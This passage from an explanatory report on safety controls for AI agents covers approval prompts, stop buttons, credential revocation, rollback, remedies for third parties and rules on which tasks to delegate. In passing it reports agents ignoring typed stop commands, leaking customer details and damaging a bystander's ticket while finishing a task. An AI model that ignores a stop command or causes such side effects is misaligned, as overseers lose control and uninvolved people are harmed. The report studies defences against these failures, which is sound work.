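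Adding approval prompts can make the important ones less effective, since people approve more dangerous requests as prompts accumulate. South and colleagues suggest automatically allowing actions that the rules clearly permit, blocking those the rules forbid and asking the user about the rest. They acknowledge that it can be hard to decide which actions need a person's approval.

A stop command is for errors that get past the checkpoint. Typed commands failed to stop Yue's email agent, so a stop button should make the harness block further tool calls, regardless of the model's output.

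The user can also revoke the agent's credentials. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should also cancel pending automatic actions, and that users should be able to revoke access without closing their own accounts. Revocation is more reliable if the agent never had the password. *AI Identity* describes keeping the credentials in a separate vault and giving the agent only a reference to them. The user can then cut off access at the vault, even if a copy of the agent is still running on another machine.

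Tomašev and colleagues want revocation to spread automatically to every agent further down the chain. This gets complicated when several people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as someone else has validly authorised it. That stops one employee from accidentally cutting off colleagues, but an employee who revokes access can't assume the agent has lost it.

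Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If the booking agent cancels the old flight before buying the new one, a stop between the two steps leaves the woman without a flight. The airline can avoid this by treating the exchange as one step that either succeeds completely or changes nothing. Where that isn't possible, the agent should secure the new seat before giving up the old one.

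### Undoing what can be undone

Rollback works well for files and databases, as it did for Lemkin, but it also removes any good work done since the last snapshot (saved copy). Snapshots are therefore most useful when the harness takes one just before each risky change.

Rollback can't remove copies that have left the system. The company can restore its customer table and delete the sent email from its own server, but the recipient has already read the email. Restoring a buyer's records likewise does not return the money from a payment. These actions need compensation, such as a refund, a correction or payment for a replacement ticket. Shi and DiFranzo advise developers to work out the remedy for each kind of action before releasing the agent, and to require stronger checks where no remedy exists.

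A short delay can make some actions reversible. If the mail server holds each message for ten minutes, the employee can cancel one before it goes out. The delay does little harm when the message is a routine account update, but it helps only if someone looks at the message or an automatic check flags it.

There is much less evidence on how well undo features work for users. Shi and DiFranzo propose controls but do not test them. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) comes closer by testing whether agents recover when their tools fail. It assigned 648 runs to each of three OpenAI models, all old by late 2026. An independent checker inspected the resulting files and records, including for changes to things the agent should have left alone. This is a good test of whether an agent can finish a task without causing other damage, but it does not measure whether a person would notice a mistake, find the undo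 button and get everything back.

### Complaints from people who never used the agent

The brother in the flight example didn't ask the agent for anything and can't see its trace. Shi and DiFranzo would give the exchange its own identifier, which he could quote to the organisation responsible. The organisation should let him complain without his sister's login or her original instruction, and tell him who will review the complaint and what remedies are available. It also has to keep the evidence long enough for him to discover the problem.

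The identifier has to reach the person affected by the agent's action. A company could put one at the bottom of every email its agent sends, but the second customer never received the email that revealed her details. The company would have to discover the leak and then notify her separately.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a more elaborate procedure for disputes over a task. The party doing the work deposits money before starting. The other party can challenge the result within a set period by depositing the same amount, and if software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. This gives both sides a reason to be honest, but a deposit could deter people with little money. The brother could not use this procedure, because he is not a party to the task.

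Their proposal for long chains of agents would help him more. At set points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the user for new authority. Since software can't pay, a company would have to accept the liability for it. A person with a complaint could then approach one company without working out which of several agents made the mistake.

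### Whether to delegate only what someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues proposed the rule that people should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome, but their version is less strict than Huang's reading of it. If a task is too subjective or takes too many resources to verify, they recommend dividing it into smaller parts. They also accept checks by a human expert or an outside auditor instead of software, and exempt short, low-risk tasks where the extra work would outweigh the benefit.

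Huang thinks most open-ended use would fail the test, but neither he nor Tomašev and colleagues estimate how much everyday use would fail. A few examples suggest that a strict version of the test would exclude a lot of it.

| Task | What software could check | What it could not easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Move a flight | Traveller, date and price | Little, if the request is clear |
| Delete duplicate photos | Whether an identical copy remains | Which of two similar shots to keep |
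| Email a client an update | Recipient and other customers' names | Whether the message is tactful and complete |
| Compare annual passes | Arithmetic and source of each price | Assumptions the user never mentioned |
| Plan a holiday | Dates and total cost | Whether the user would enjoy it |

Only the flight task clearly passes. Dividing the other tasks into parts helps with some errors, but an email can go to the right recipient, be the right length and contain no stranger's details, and still offend the client. Research is difficult because checking the answer properly may take as long as finding it.

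An agent can also cause damage while achieving the correct outcome. The booking agent did move the woman's flight to Friday, but a useful check has to cover what should stay the same, as the one in *AgentFaultBench* does. In this case, that includes her brother's ticket.

A weaker rule would depend on whether someone can repair the mistake:

1. If someone can undo the action and is likely to notice a mistake in time, the agent may go ahead.
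2. If nobody can fully undo it, software or a person should first check the facts that would do the most harm if they were wrong.
3. If nobody can check those facts either, the agent should prepare the action and leave the decision to a person.

The agent could then draft emails freely, but the harness would check each one for other customers' names before sending it. It could move duplicate photos to a recycle bin without asking, but not delete them permanently. It could plan a holiday without any check until it started to book things.

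This rule would probably interrupt people much less. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took forty actions per session would attempt an irreversible action about once every three sessions. An agent that mainly sends email would do so far more often, so most of its checks would need to be automatic.

Neither Tomašev et al. nor South et al. test whether people make better decisions when they approve outcomes instead of individual steps. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but a plan describes the agent's intended actions, not their outcome. The rejection rate also doesn't show how many rejected plans would have caused harm.

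The weaker rule is also risky when people notice mistakes later than they expect. If an agent moves a photo to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days, a user who first looks for the photo in the sixth week can no longer restore it.
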